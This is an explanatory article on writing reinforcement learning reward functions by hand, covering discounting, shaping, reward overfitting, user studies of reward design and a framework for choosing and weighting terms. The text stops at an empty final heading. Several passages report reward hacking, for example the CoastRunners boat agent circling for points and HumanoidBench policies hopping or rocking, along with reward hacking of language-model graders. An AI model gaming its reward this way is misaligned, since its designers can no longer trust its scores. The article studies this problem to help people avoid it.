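# Writing reward functions by hand for reinforcement learning: good practice, and whether it can be taught or checked

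## What is a reward function, and why is it hard to write one by hand?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying things out. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, rather than being shown the right action. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make the total reward as large as possible. The reward function is the formula that produces these numbers. It defines the task, so the same agent with the same learning algorithm will learn different behaviour under different reward functions.

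The reward function for a board game can be as simple as 1 for a win and 0 for everything else. A walking robot or a self-driving car comes with no such formula, so an engineer usually writes one, trains an agent on it, watches the result and edits the formula until the behaviour looks right. This is called trial-and-error reward design. Textbooks say little about designing reward functions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) counted four paragraphs in the field's standard textbook, by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, on doing this without a known performance measure to start from.

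### States, actions and returns

At each time step, the agent's environment is in some state s. For a delivery robot, the state is its position, its speed and the obstacles nearby. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run, from start to finish.

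Training maximises the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a delivery robot gets −1 for each of its first three moves and +10 for the fourth, which brings it to the door. With γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. Without discounting (γ = 1), it is 7. With γ = 0.5, it is −1 − 0.5 − 0.25 + 1.25 = −0.5, and if standing still earns 0, the robot does best by never leaving. The rewards are the same in all three cases, so choosing the discount factor is part of defining the task.

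Chance can affect both the environment and the agent's choices, so training aims to maximize the expected return, which is the average return over the trajectories a policy produces. The expected return ranks all policies before any learning happens. Small changes to the rewards can change this ranking. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses the example of a grid of cells with a goal in one of them. If the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches the goal, the return is minus the number of steps, and the best policy is the quickest one. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the best policy, but adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the agent does best by never reaching the goal. Knox notes that adding a constant is harmless if all trajectories from any given state have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal or a failure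 usually don't meet that condition.

### The task metric and the reward design problem

A designer judges a trained delivery robot by how many parcels arrived and how many people it bumped into. This is the task metric, and it may differ from the reward that the robot trained on. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave the relation between the two its standard form, with evolution as their model. Natural selection acts on reproductive success, but an animal learns from rewards that evolution has built into its body. Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward function as the one that, given to a particular agent, yields the highest expected fitness over the environments the agent might face. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, write the same idea as

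r* = argmaxᵣ E[M(τ)], where τ is a trajectory of the policy π₍r,D₎

The reward design problem is to find the reward function r whose trained agent scores best on the task metric M. Training on a candidate r in the learning set-up D (the algorithm, its settings and the environment) produces the policy π₍r,D₎.

Because the learner is part of this formula, how well a reward function works depends on the agent's abilities and how long it has to learn. Even a designer who knows M exactly may therefore do better with a different r. Singh and colleagues showed this in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty, where an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one on every step when it is not hungry. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which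 assigned a number to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so it penalised thirst, which the fitness measure ignores. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one had a thirst penalty of this kind. Performance peaked when the penalty, measured as the gap between the two numbers, was 0.04, and some functions rewarded quenched thirst so much that the agent rarely ate.

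Finding that gap took an exhaustive computer search and an exact metric to score each candidate. People who write rewards by hand rarely have either. Singh and colleagues explain the difference between the best reward and the metric by the agent's limits. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead considers a designer who makes mistakes, and treats the function she writes as a proxy for the true reward. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where possible. She has only grass and dirt in mind. The robot later encounters lava, which her formula has no term for, and drives into it. Testing on grass and dirt could not have exposed the omission, because a function with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there.

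Often nobody has written down M. For driving, Knox and colleagues list progress, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on pedestrians, other road users and the climate. All of these have to be combined into a single number, and passengers, manufacturers, regulators and nearby residents would weigh them differently. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether such a function serves the people it affects. The designer is then maximising something that exists only as people's judgement, and can apply that judgement only by looking at what trained agents do.

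### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and weighted sums

Where the metric is clear, it tends to be sparse, meaning that it is non-zero only at rare events. Booth and colleagues give the example of a metric that is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent acts more or less at random and may never receive such a reward. If success takes one particular sequence of twenty moves, with four choices at each, an agent choosing at random will find it about once in a trillion attempts. Until the agent first succeeds, every trajectory has a return of 0, so the algorithm cannot use the returns to rank policies.

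A dense reward gives a signal at most steps. Designers usually build one by measuring several things and adding them up, as in this function for the delivery robot:

```python
def reward(dist_before, dist_after, energy, collided, arrived):
    progress = dist_before - dist_after    # metres gained this step
    return (  1.0 * progress
            - 0.1 * energy                 # units used this step
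            - 5.0 * collided               # 1 if it hit something, else 0
            + 10.0 * arrived )             # 1 on reaching the door, else 0
```

Each measured quantity is a reward term, and the number in front of it is its weight. The arrival term alone would be a sparse reward. The progress term makes the function dense because it changes whenever the robot moves nearer to or further from the goal. The weights act as exchange rates between the terms, even if the designer didn't think of them that way. Here, one collision lowers the reward as much as using fifty units of energy. If going around an obstacle uses sixty extra units, the robot gets a higher return by hitting the obstacle, leaving discounting aside.

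Most reward functions written in Python have this shape, according to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward writing. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write reward code. One example in the paper is for a robot hand that must turn an object to a target orientation. It adds 0.5 times a rotation term and 0.3 times a term for how close the fingertips are to the object, then subtracts 0.2 times an "angular velocity penalty". This penalty is odd because it is smaller for a fast spin than for a moderate one. It starts when the object's spin passes a threshold of 0.5, is largest just above the threshold, and then decays exponentially until it is almost zero at a speed of 1.5. This may have done no harm in training, but a reader who went by the term's name would expect the penalty to grow with speed.

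### The boat that did not finish the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of a reasonable-looking reward going wrong. The company trained an agent on CoastRunners, a video game about boat racing. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the course quickly, ahead of the other boats, but players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by progressing round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

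The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets again and again, timing its movements to hit each target just as it reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way.

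Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designer did not intend. The learning algorithm had worked well, but the assumption about the score was wrong. It was a natural assumption, because a person who is already trying to finish the race hits targets along the way. Training an agent on the score alone does not reward it for doing both. OpenAI had also included the game in an internal racing benchmark that used the same score to measure success. The agent outscored people on it, so the problem only became clear when someone watched the boat.

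### Learnable or faithful

If the agent had been rewarded only for finishing the course, it would have had nothing to gain in the lagoon. But it might also have learned nothing, if a boat steered at random rarely finishes. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes this as a trade-off between two extremes: rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer wants, and rewards that are well aligned but too sparse to learn from.

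Despite this trade-off, a given task may well have a reward that is both dense and faithful. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) points out that countless reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour, and some of them let an agent learn it much faster than others. But it is hard to tell a good dense reward from similar ones that reward the wrong behaviour. In the grid world from Knox's slides, a designer might give +1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. The return then counts steps towards the goal, even if the agent never arrives. An agent that starts four cells away gets 4 by going straight to the goal, which ends the episode, whereas one that steps back and forth gets 1 on every second move for as long as it likes. The progress term in the delivery robot's code looks like a minor variant of this formula, but it avoids the problem because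 a step away from the door subtracts as much as the step back adds.

Designers can't reliably see the difference during training either. Knox and colleagues warn that added hints can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the agent can reach. The designer sees the faster learning but has nothing to compare the final result with.

### "What, not how"

The usual advice follows from cases like these. Sutton and Barto's textbook, as quoted by Booth and colleagues, recommends using the reward to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." Russell and Norvig give a similar rule in their textbook on artificial intelligence, which Knox and colleagues shorten to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them." For example, a chess program should get its reward for winning. If it also gets points for capturing pieces, it may learn to capture them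 even when doing so loses the game.

The argument for leaving advice about method out of a reward function is that such advice holds only in the situations the designer had in mind. Knox and colleagues reproduce a published reward function for highway driving that adds a term for speed, subtracts 10 for a collision, adds 0.5 for overtaking another vehicle and subtracts 0.25 for changing lane. Speed and collisions are at least close to outcomes that people care about. The terms for overtaking and changing lane reflect opinions about how good drivers behave, and those opinions can be wrong. Knox and colleagues observe that a penalty for changing lane discourages a car from moving over to leave more room for a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. The overtaking bonus also means that twenty overtakings cancel out the penalty for one crash. Sutton and Barto suggest putting the designer's knowledge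 into the agent's initial policy or its initial value function, which is its starting estimate of the return to expect from each state. Both affect where learning begins without changing the reward.

Booth and colleagues report that designers seldom keep to the rule in practice. The main reason is that rewards for outcomes are often sparse. The value of a car journey, for instance, depends largely on whether the car arrived, and after minutes or hours of driving it is hard to work out which of many thousands of actions deserve the credit. The obvious remedy is to reward good habits along the way, a form of what researchers call shaping. Designers can also do this without noticing, because if they have never written down the true objective, they have no clear way to distinguish measuring an outcome from hinting at a method.

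Another, more respectable reason to include hints about method in a reward is that they can help the agent learn. The thirst penalty in Hungry-Thirsty is such a hint, and the agents that received it did better on a metric that ignores thirst. The rule protects a designer against rewarding the wrong thing, but it does not guarantee that the agent will learn in the time available. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the rule, make exceptions to it themselves. Booth and colleagues note that for Dyna-Q+, one of the agents in Sutton and Barto's textbook, the two replace the reward r with r + κ√τ, where κ is an adjustable constant and τ a number of time steps, to encourage exploration.

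## How do practitioners write rewards, and how often do they go wrong?

Most of the direct evidence on this question comes from Booth and colleagues. They surveyed practitioners, trained agents on thousands of reward functions, and then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning write rewards for a small task. More than half submitted a function that rewarded the wrong behaviour in at least some layouts.

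### What practitioners report

The survey's 24 respondents came from the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies and from two US research universities. All of them had designed a reward function in the past year, and half had most recently designed one for a robot. Twenty-two (92 per cent) had refined their latest function by trial and error. Knox and colleagues had found the same practice in every publication they surveyed on reinforcement learning for driving.

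Respondents could give more than one answer about how they wrote the first version of their reward function. Fifteen used intuition about how the agent would learn, 15 took over a function someone else had written, 13 built in knowledge of how the agent should behave, and only 10 specified a performance objective for the task. So only a minority began as textbooks advise, by rewarding outcomes and leaving out methods.

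Eighteen respondents judged their rewards by watching the agent after training, and 15 plotted a performance metric. Only two scored example trajectories. Seven had caught an agent using a loophole in the reward, and 13 had changed the reward because the agent stopped improving before its performance was satisfactory. Only four reported no suboptimal behaviour. These are the recollections of a few volunteers, so the smaller differences mean little, but 22 out of 24 is hard to attribute to chance.

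### The Hungry-Thirsty task

Booth and colleagues used a shorter version of Hungry-Thirsty, Singh and colleagues' grid task in which a thirsty agent cannot eat, in their experiments. Each run, or episode, lasts 200 steps, and walls block some moves. On each step the agent moves, eats or drinks. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step. An agent that isn't thirsty has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step, and it then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is again the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry.

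The four numbers that make up a reward function always come in this order:

[hungry and thirsty, hungry but not thirsty, fed but thirsty, fed and not thirsty]

In this notation, the task metric is [0, 0, 1, 1]. An agent that maximises this metric walks to the food, eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks, and goes back to the food.

### The same reward with a different learner

A designer who tunes a reward by watching agents sees only agents trained with particular algorithms and settings. The result can be reward overfitting, where agents trained with the chosen reward function score best on the task metric in those set-ups, but some other function would do better across the wider range of set-ups where people might use it. The term comes from supervised learning, where a model can fit its training examples closely and fail on new ones.

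To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues gave each of the four numbers one of nine values between −1 and 1. They dropped combinations that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each function, for 2,000 episodes per agent, using Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of the expected return from each action in each state. Each function's score was the task metric summed over all of training and averaged across its ten agents, so functions that agents learned from quickly scored higher.

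They then repeated this with a different discount factor or learning rate, which sets how much each new experience changes the agent's estimates. Training on all 5,196 functions was too slow for the three algorithms that use neural networks (PPO, A2C and DDQN), so for those comparisons they used 107 functions that participants in the later study had written by hand, all of them valid in easy layouts.

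The table gives the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the scores in each pair of set-ups. Tau is 1 if two rankings agree on the order of every pair of reward functions, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they agree no more often than chance.

| Set-ups compared | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
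| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

A correlation of 0.07 means that if one function beats another at a discount factor of 0.99, it also does so at 0.8 about 53 or 54% of the time, leaving ties aside, which is barely better than chance. The correlations between algorithms are small, and with only 107 functions their true values could easily be zero or slightly positive, but a strong correlation would have shown up.

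Some of this disagreement may be noise. Agents trained on the same reward perform differently from run to run, so an average of ten runs is a rough estimate, and this noise pushes any rank correlation towards zero. The follow-up tests are better evidence because they used many more runs. The function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 13,000 over 1,000 runs at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8. For [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], the first ten runs gave 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. With thirty further runs, the gap narrowed to about 139,000 for DDQN and 15,000 for A2C. Some narrowing was likely because the researchers had picked this function for its extreme difference, but the gap was still large.

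More encouragingly, one reward function in the follow-ups did well at several discount factors. [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] was the best function at 0.99, did about as well at 0.5 as the function that had come first there, and did better at 0.8 than the apparent winner. It is the task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], multiplied by 0.55 with 0.05 subtracted. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, subtracting a constant doesn't change which policy is best. The metric itself came first among the 107 handwritten functions for both PPO and A2C. However, when the learning rate rose to 0.25, a function with a much larger reward for being fed but thirsty did better than the rescaled metric.

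Work outside gridworlds suggests the same. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) automatically tuned reward weights and the learning algorithm's settings together, for tasks such as landing a spacecraft and making a simulated humanoid walk. According to the paper, its published weights need the matching algorithm settings to perform best.

Overfitting matters most when someone reuses a reward, as 15 of the 24 survey respondents had done. It can also make comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes a reward with its own algorithm and then tests another algorithm on it, the second may do worse only because the reward doesn't suit it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward that states the task and stays fixed, and another for training that each algorithm's users may tune.

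### Thirty experts and one small task

The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Each had done research on reinforcement learning, used it in research, or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were PhD students, five were master's students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and one was a postdoctoral researcher, so "expert" is too strong a word for some of them.

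Each participant received $40 and had an hour to work in a notebook interface. They chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, trained at least three agents, and talked aloud as they worked. The interface plotted the true task metric during training and let them watch the trained agent. The food and water moved to new corners each time someone trained an agent, so the reward had to work for any layout. The first 12 participants used a six-by-six grid. They struggled, so the researchers shrank the grid to four by four for the other 18.

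Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward with value iteration, which computes the best policy directly from the rules of the task, so luck in training could not affect the result. They counted a reward as valid in a given layout if its best policy scored as well on the task metric as the best policy for [0, 0, 1, 1]. With food and water in the closest corners, 25 of the 30 participants (83 per cent) had valid rewards. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 (47 per cent) did, four of the 12 on the larger grid and ten of the 18 on the smaller one. The test used each participant's own discount factor, so four sound reward values could also fail because the participant had set it too low for the agent to walk to distant food.

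Almost all participants revised their reward functions, trying 4.1 different ones on average. 97 per cent added shaping rewards, although every available algorithm could learn from the sparse metric. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] would have been valid in every layout. About half explained at least one change by pointing to an error they had noticed, while others guessed. P28, for example, reasoned about three of the four numbers and then said of the last, "I'll just assign some arbitrary small value."

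To check for overfitting, the researchers also trained standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C on every function that each participant had tried. They counted a final choice as overfitted if, with any one of the three algorithms, an earlier attempt beat it by at least 20,000 over 5,000 episodes, an average of four extra fed steps per 200-step episode. By this measure, 15 of 22 eligible participants (68 per cent) had overfitted. P20 had tried a function that scored 138,092 with DDQN but submitted one that scored 1,031.

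Under a different definition, which compares averages across the three algorithms, the figure falls to 11 of 24 (46 per cent). The researchers had also promised a $10 bonus to the ten participants whose reward, algorithm and settings worked best together, so participants had no reason to care how their reward would do with another algorithm. Overfitting was sensible under those rules, though it would still hurt anyone who later reused the reward. The validity results are more worrying, because participants did have a reason to write a reward that worked in every layout.

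### Scoring states instead of behaviour

To find out why so many rewards were invalid, Booth and colleagues went through the transcripts and grouped participants' statements into themes. Most participants (83 per cent) wrote their rewards by judging how good it was to be in each state. They gave the best state the highest number, the worst the lowest, and the other two numbers in between. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time or how often the agent would visit a state.

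P25, for example, gave 1 to being fed and not thirsty and −1 to being hungry and thirsty. This participant reasoned that it was better to be free of thirst than free of hunger, and so gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being fed but thirsty. This makes sense as a ranking of states, because a thirsty agent can't eat, but the best policy for this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

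A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance in the four-by-four grid. If drinking keeps thirst away, an agent that drinks on every step is always hungry but never thirsty. It earns a reward of 0.3 per step, or 60 over an episode, but scores 0 on the task metric because it never eats.

The alternative is to travel back and forth. Once the agent reaches the food, thirst strikes on average on the tenth step of eating. A typical successful round trip then looks like this:

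| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eating, not thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| Eating on the step when thirst strikes | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinking | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | 0.09 on average | 2.65 |

So even a successful trip earns less than a third as much per step as staying put, because the walk back cancels everything the agent gained by eating. Most trips go worse, since the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. On the other trips the agent has to turn round before eating, and it loses 1 on every thirsty step. Including these failed trips, travelling earns about −0.08 per step. Even if the agent could become thirsty while drinking, staying put would still earn a little under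 0.2 per step.

With the food only three steps away, the same calculation gives about 0.32 per step for travelling and 0.30 for staying. Travelling is now slightly better, so a designer who tested this reward in an easy layout could see the agent eat and conclude that the reward was fine.

P25 could have avoided the mistake without changing the ranking of the four states. The function [−1.0, −0.5, −0.6, 1.0] puts them in the same order, but staying at the water earns −0.5 per step and travelling nine steps each way earns about −0.39, so the agent does better by travelling. The best policy depends on each state's reward multiplied by the time the agent spends there, and a ranking doesn't specify how large the rewards are relative to each other. P25 gave a middling state a modest-looking reward of 0.3, which an agent can collect 200 times.

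From their reading of the transcripts, Booth and colleagues conclude that this way of scoring states was the main cause of the invalid rewards. About 25 participants talked this way and 16 wrote invalid rewards, so at least nine of the 25 must have written valid ones. Being aware of the problem did not always prevent it. P23 pointed out that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would lead the agent to collect reward at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own function, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], includes such a reward and fails when the food and water are in opposite corners.

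### Non-experts, goals and rewards

These frequent failures came from people with training in the field. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested people recruited online, most of whom had never taken a course in AI. It compared rewards with goals, which are lists of facts that should be true when the task ends. The researchers expected goals to be easier.

The three tasks were a robot carrying a suitcase through a workspace, a robot stacking blocks, and a self-driving car that had to deliver a passenger and keep its battery charged. Each task had six or seven facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", and four or five actions, including one that ended the task. Participants watched a video of the desired behaviour and then specified it both as a goal and as a reward. To write a reward, they filled in a table of scores for taking each action while each fact was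 true. A reward was correct if its best policy reproduced the behaviour in the video. A separate group saw a goal or reward and picked the matching behaviour from three videos.

| Version of the study | Participants | Answers per method | Goals correct | Rewards correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main writing study, three tasks | 15 | 45 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also marked facts that became false | 5 | 15 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
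| Suitcase task only, scores for facts without actions | 15 | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Predicting behaviour, three tasks | 15 | 45 | 93.3% | 91.1% |

Rewards did much better than goals in the main study, mainly because people misunderstood goals. They listed intermediate steps, such as the robot holding the suitcase, even when the robot had put it down by the end. Such a goal is impossible to meet, whereas a reward can score intermediate steps. The advantage disappeared once the videos marked which facts had become false.

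Rani and colleagues conclude that non-experts are about as good at writing rewards as at writing goals. The samples are too small to show that the two are equal, since one answer changes a percentage by almost seven points in the versions with 15 answers. In the main study, participants took 149 seconds on average to write a reward and 82 to write a goal, and most found goals easier.

Although the non-experts did as well with rewards as with goals, 53 per cent of their rewards in the main study were wrong. The share was the same in the study of experts, but this is a coincidence, because the tasks were different. A non-expert had to reproduce one behaviour, from one starting point, in a world without chance, and had just watched that behaviour in a video. An expert's reward had to work in 12 layouts with random thirst, and the right behaviour was a cycle that the agent had to keep repeating.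 State-scoring is dangerous because agents can get stuck in loops, but Rani and colleagues note that this could not happen in the non-experts' tasks.

Task difficulty can explain why one study's results are hopeful and the other's alarming. Moving the food and water further apart cut the success rate from 83 to 47 per cent for the same experts using the same rewards. Neither study gave experts and non-experts the same task, so the two studies don't show how much expertise helps.

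### Evidence from outside the laboratory

These failure rates don't carry over directly to working engineers. An hour is very little time to design a reward, and people with years of experience might avoid some of the students' mistakes. But the participants' task was also easier in some ways. They had a task metric that someone had already written down and a plot of it on the screen, while an engineer working on a car or a household robot often has neither. Their reward also had only four numbers, which leaves far fewer ways to go wrong than a reward that combines a dozen measurements.

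Nobody seems to have repeated the survey of practitioners or run the expert study at a larger scale. The closest later studies are smaller and test aids for designers. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), 11 practitioners chose between rewards for Hungry-Thirsty. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), 11 tuned weights in a more complex environment.

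The most recent interviews are about a related job, writing graders, which are the programs or models that score a language model's output during training. In an early 2026 article for the research organisation Epoch AI, Barber and Denain reported interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that build training tasks. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. One founder said that checking for it takes "many many iterations", so trial and error is apparently normal there too. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account by practitioners who train language models, says, "The reward you wrote is rarely the reward you meant." *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), which reviews papers on training models to write and repair code, lists poor proxies for the real aim among the common failures. None of these sources gives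 a figure for how often rewards fail.

Rewards that experts have polished and published can also fail. HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, includes handwritten rewards for walking and crawling. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found nine trained policies that earned more than 75 per cent of the available reward on these tasks, but human raters judged the movement of all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote two simple control programs by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place.

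## How should a task be broken into terms, and how should the terms be weighted?

Most of the practitioners Booth and colleagues surveyed started with intuition or someone else's formula and then edited it. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose starting with the purposes of the task. The designer begins with a plain-language description, works out the objectives and how to measure them, chooses which measurements to put in the reward, and combines them in a weighted sum, with weights fitted to a person's preferences between trajectories. The paper presents the method and some theory, but reports no user test and no agent trained on a reward made this way.

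### From objectives to measurements

The designer lists everything people want from the task and asks of each item why it matters. The answer replaces the item, and the questioning goes on until only fundamental objectives remain, meaning things people want for their own sake. Shi and Knox take the idea from Ralph Keeney's 1992 book *Value-Focused Thinking*, which advises people to settle what they value before they look at their options. Each fundamental objective then needs at least one measurable stand-in, which Shi and Knox call an outcome variable. Their examples come from driving:

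| What people first ask for | Fundamental objective | Outcome variable |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid traffic, avoid construction | Minimise time | Trip duration in seconds |
| Avoid tolls, take fuel-efficient routes | Minimise cost | Trip cost in dollars |
| Drive safely | Minimise collisions | Peak acceleration, or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) |
| Drive smoothly | Minimise passenger discomfort | Passenger satisfaction score |

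The first row shows why the questioning is useful. A reward term for avoiding traffic would reward a car for making a forty-minute detour around a five-minute queue. Trip duration measures the queue and the detour in the same unit, so the car can compare them. The questioning gives designers a practical way to follow the textbook rule of rewarding "what, not how". Designers must still judge when to stop, because Shi and Knox's test is that the fundamental objectives should satisfactorily cover the original ones.

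The measurements deserve more suspicion than the objectives. Peak acceleration is a poor stand-in for collisions, because it is high in an emergency stop that saves a cyclist and low in a slow scrape along a parked car. Contact is a better measurement, and a simulator can usually detect it directly. Shi and Knox suggest remedies for some common problems. If an objective has no measurable stand-in, the designer can split it into more concrete parts. If the training set-up can't observe an outcome, the designer can measure one of its causes. If an agent could game one measurement, the designer can use several different ones, which may together be hard to game without doing roughly what the designer wanted. Shi and Knox give no evidence on how many measurements that takes.

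### Leaving out what the causes already cover

The list of outcomes is usually longer than the reward needs to be, and some items overlap. Shi and Knox thin it out with a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each outcome to the outcomes it affects. Suppose a taxi company cares about the driver's pay, passenger satisfaction and brake wear, and draws this graph:

- trip time → driver's pay
- trip time → passenger satisfaction
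- hard braking → passenger satisfaction
- hard braking → brake wear

Each outcome also has a score for how hard it is to measure. For example, trip time might score 1, hard braking 2, pay 1, and brake wear 4. Satisfaction might score 8 because somebody has to survey the passengers.

A set of reward terms covers an outcome if it includes that outcome, or if the outcome has direct causes in the graph and the set covers all of them. A term for hard braking alone covers brake wear, but not pay or passenger satisfaction, which also depends on trip time. Terms for trip time and hard braking together cover all three outcomes the company cares about at a cost of 3, whereas measuring those outcomes directly would cost 13. Including all five terms would punish a single hard brake several times, a fault the designer can look for before training.

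With five outcomes, a designer can choose the terms by hand. For larger graphs, Shi and Knox prove that a set of terms is a valid cover exactly when it blocks every path from a root cause to an outcome the designer cares about. Finding the minimum-cost cover is therefore a minimum cut problem, like finding the cheapest set of valves that shuts off a network of pipes, and standard algorithms solve it quickly.

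The answer can be wrong if the graph leaves out a cause. Suppose passengers also dislike sharp turns. Once the company adds sharp turns to the graph as a cause of satisfaction, the two terms no longer cover satisfaction, and the simplest fix is probably a third term for turning. But if nobody thinks of sharp turns, satisfaction still counts as covered under the rule, and the car has no incentive to slow down for corners. Even with full coverage, a weighted sum can get the outcome wrong. Passengers may hardly notice the first five minutes of delay and resent the next five, and a single weight on trip time can't represent that.

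The covering rule is also in tension with the first step. Asking "why" moves the designer from methods towards outcomes, while the rule allows a move back towards causes, some of which are methods. Shi and Knox describe terms from higher up the graph as shaping, to be added when the agent gets too little signal to learn from. Hard braking seems acceptable as a stand-in for brake wear, but it is less acceptable as a stand-in for safety, because braking hard is sometimes the safe thing to do.

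### Fitting weights by asking questions

The taxi now has two reward terms, and its return for a trip is

G = −w_time × minutes − w_brake × hard brakes

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every comparison between trips unchanged, so only the ratio of the weights matters. People find it hard to state this ratio, but they can compare trips. Suppose a driver would accept a trip that takes 10 minutes longer to avoid one hard brake. Then the penalty for 10 minutes must be smaller than the penalty for one hard brake, so w_brake / w_time is more than 10. If the same driver would not accept a trip that takes 30 minutes longer to avoid one hard brake, the ratio is less than 30.

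The next question should be about 20 minutes, because either answer halves the range. A yes puts the ratio between 20 and 30, and a no puts it between 10 and 20. Five questions, counting this one, would narrow the original 20-minute range to less than 40 seconds. Asking about 11 minutes would be a poor choice, since the driver would probably say yes, which would rule out very little.

The same idea works with more terms. Let x be the list of outcomes of a trip, with a minus sign on anything unwanted, and let w be the list of weights. Someone who prefers trip A to trip B is saying that

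w · (x_A − x_B) ≥ 0

where the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up. For the driver's first answer, the difference between the slow trip and the quick one is (−10, +1), so the inequality is −10 w_time + w_brake ≥ 0. On a graph with w_time along the bottom and w_brake up the side, the weights that satisfy it all lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. That is a half-space. The refusal at 30 minutes gives another half-space, and the weights that fit both answers form a wedge between the two lines. The question about 20 minutes cuts through the wedge. If tolls become a third term, the lines become planes and the wedge becomes a cone with flat sides, but each answer still slices a piece off.

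With many terms, it is hard to find a question that cuts the remaining region near the middle. Shi and Knox use optimisation methods to calculate a centre of the region and place the next cut there. They then make up two trips whose outcomes differ in the required way and ask the designer to choose between them. The numbers can be rounded to make them easier to read. The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of terms and κ rises with the precision the designer wants. Greater precision therefore takes few extra questions. With two terms, ten more questions make the range about a thousand times narrower.

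All this assumes that people answer consistently. Suppose the driver's true ratio is 15, but the driver misreads the question about 20 minutes and says yes. The range becomes 20 to 30. The driver then truthfully refuses 25, 22.5 and 21.25 minutes, and the range narrows towards 20. The method only includes questions that earlier answers don't settle, so the answers can never conflict. Shi and Knox count this as an advantage, but it also hides mistakes. A designer could guard against them by repeating an early question, or by suspecting a mistake when the range keeps narrowing towards the same end.

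A weighted sum also fixes the rate of exchange between its terms. Someone might give up 10 minutes to avoid the first hard brake of a trip but only 2 to avoid the fifth. No choice of weights fits that preference, so the designer has to change the term itself, for instance by using the square root of the number of hard brakes.

### Equal weights are not equal influence

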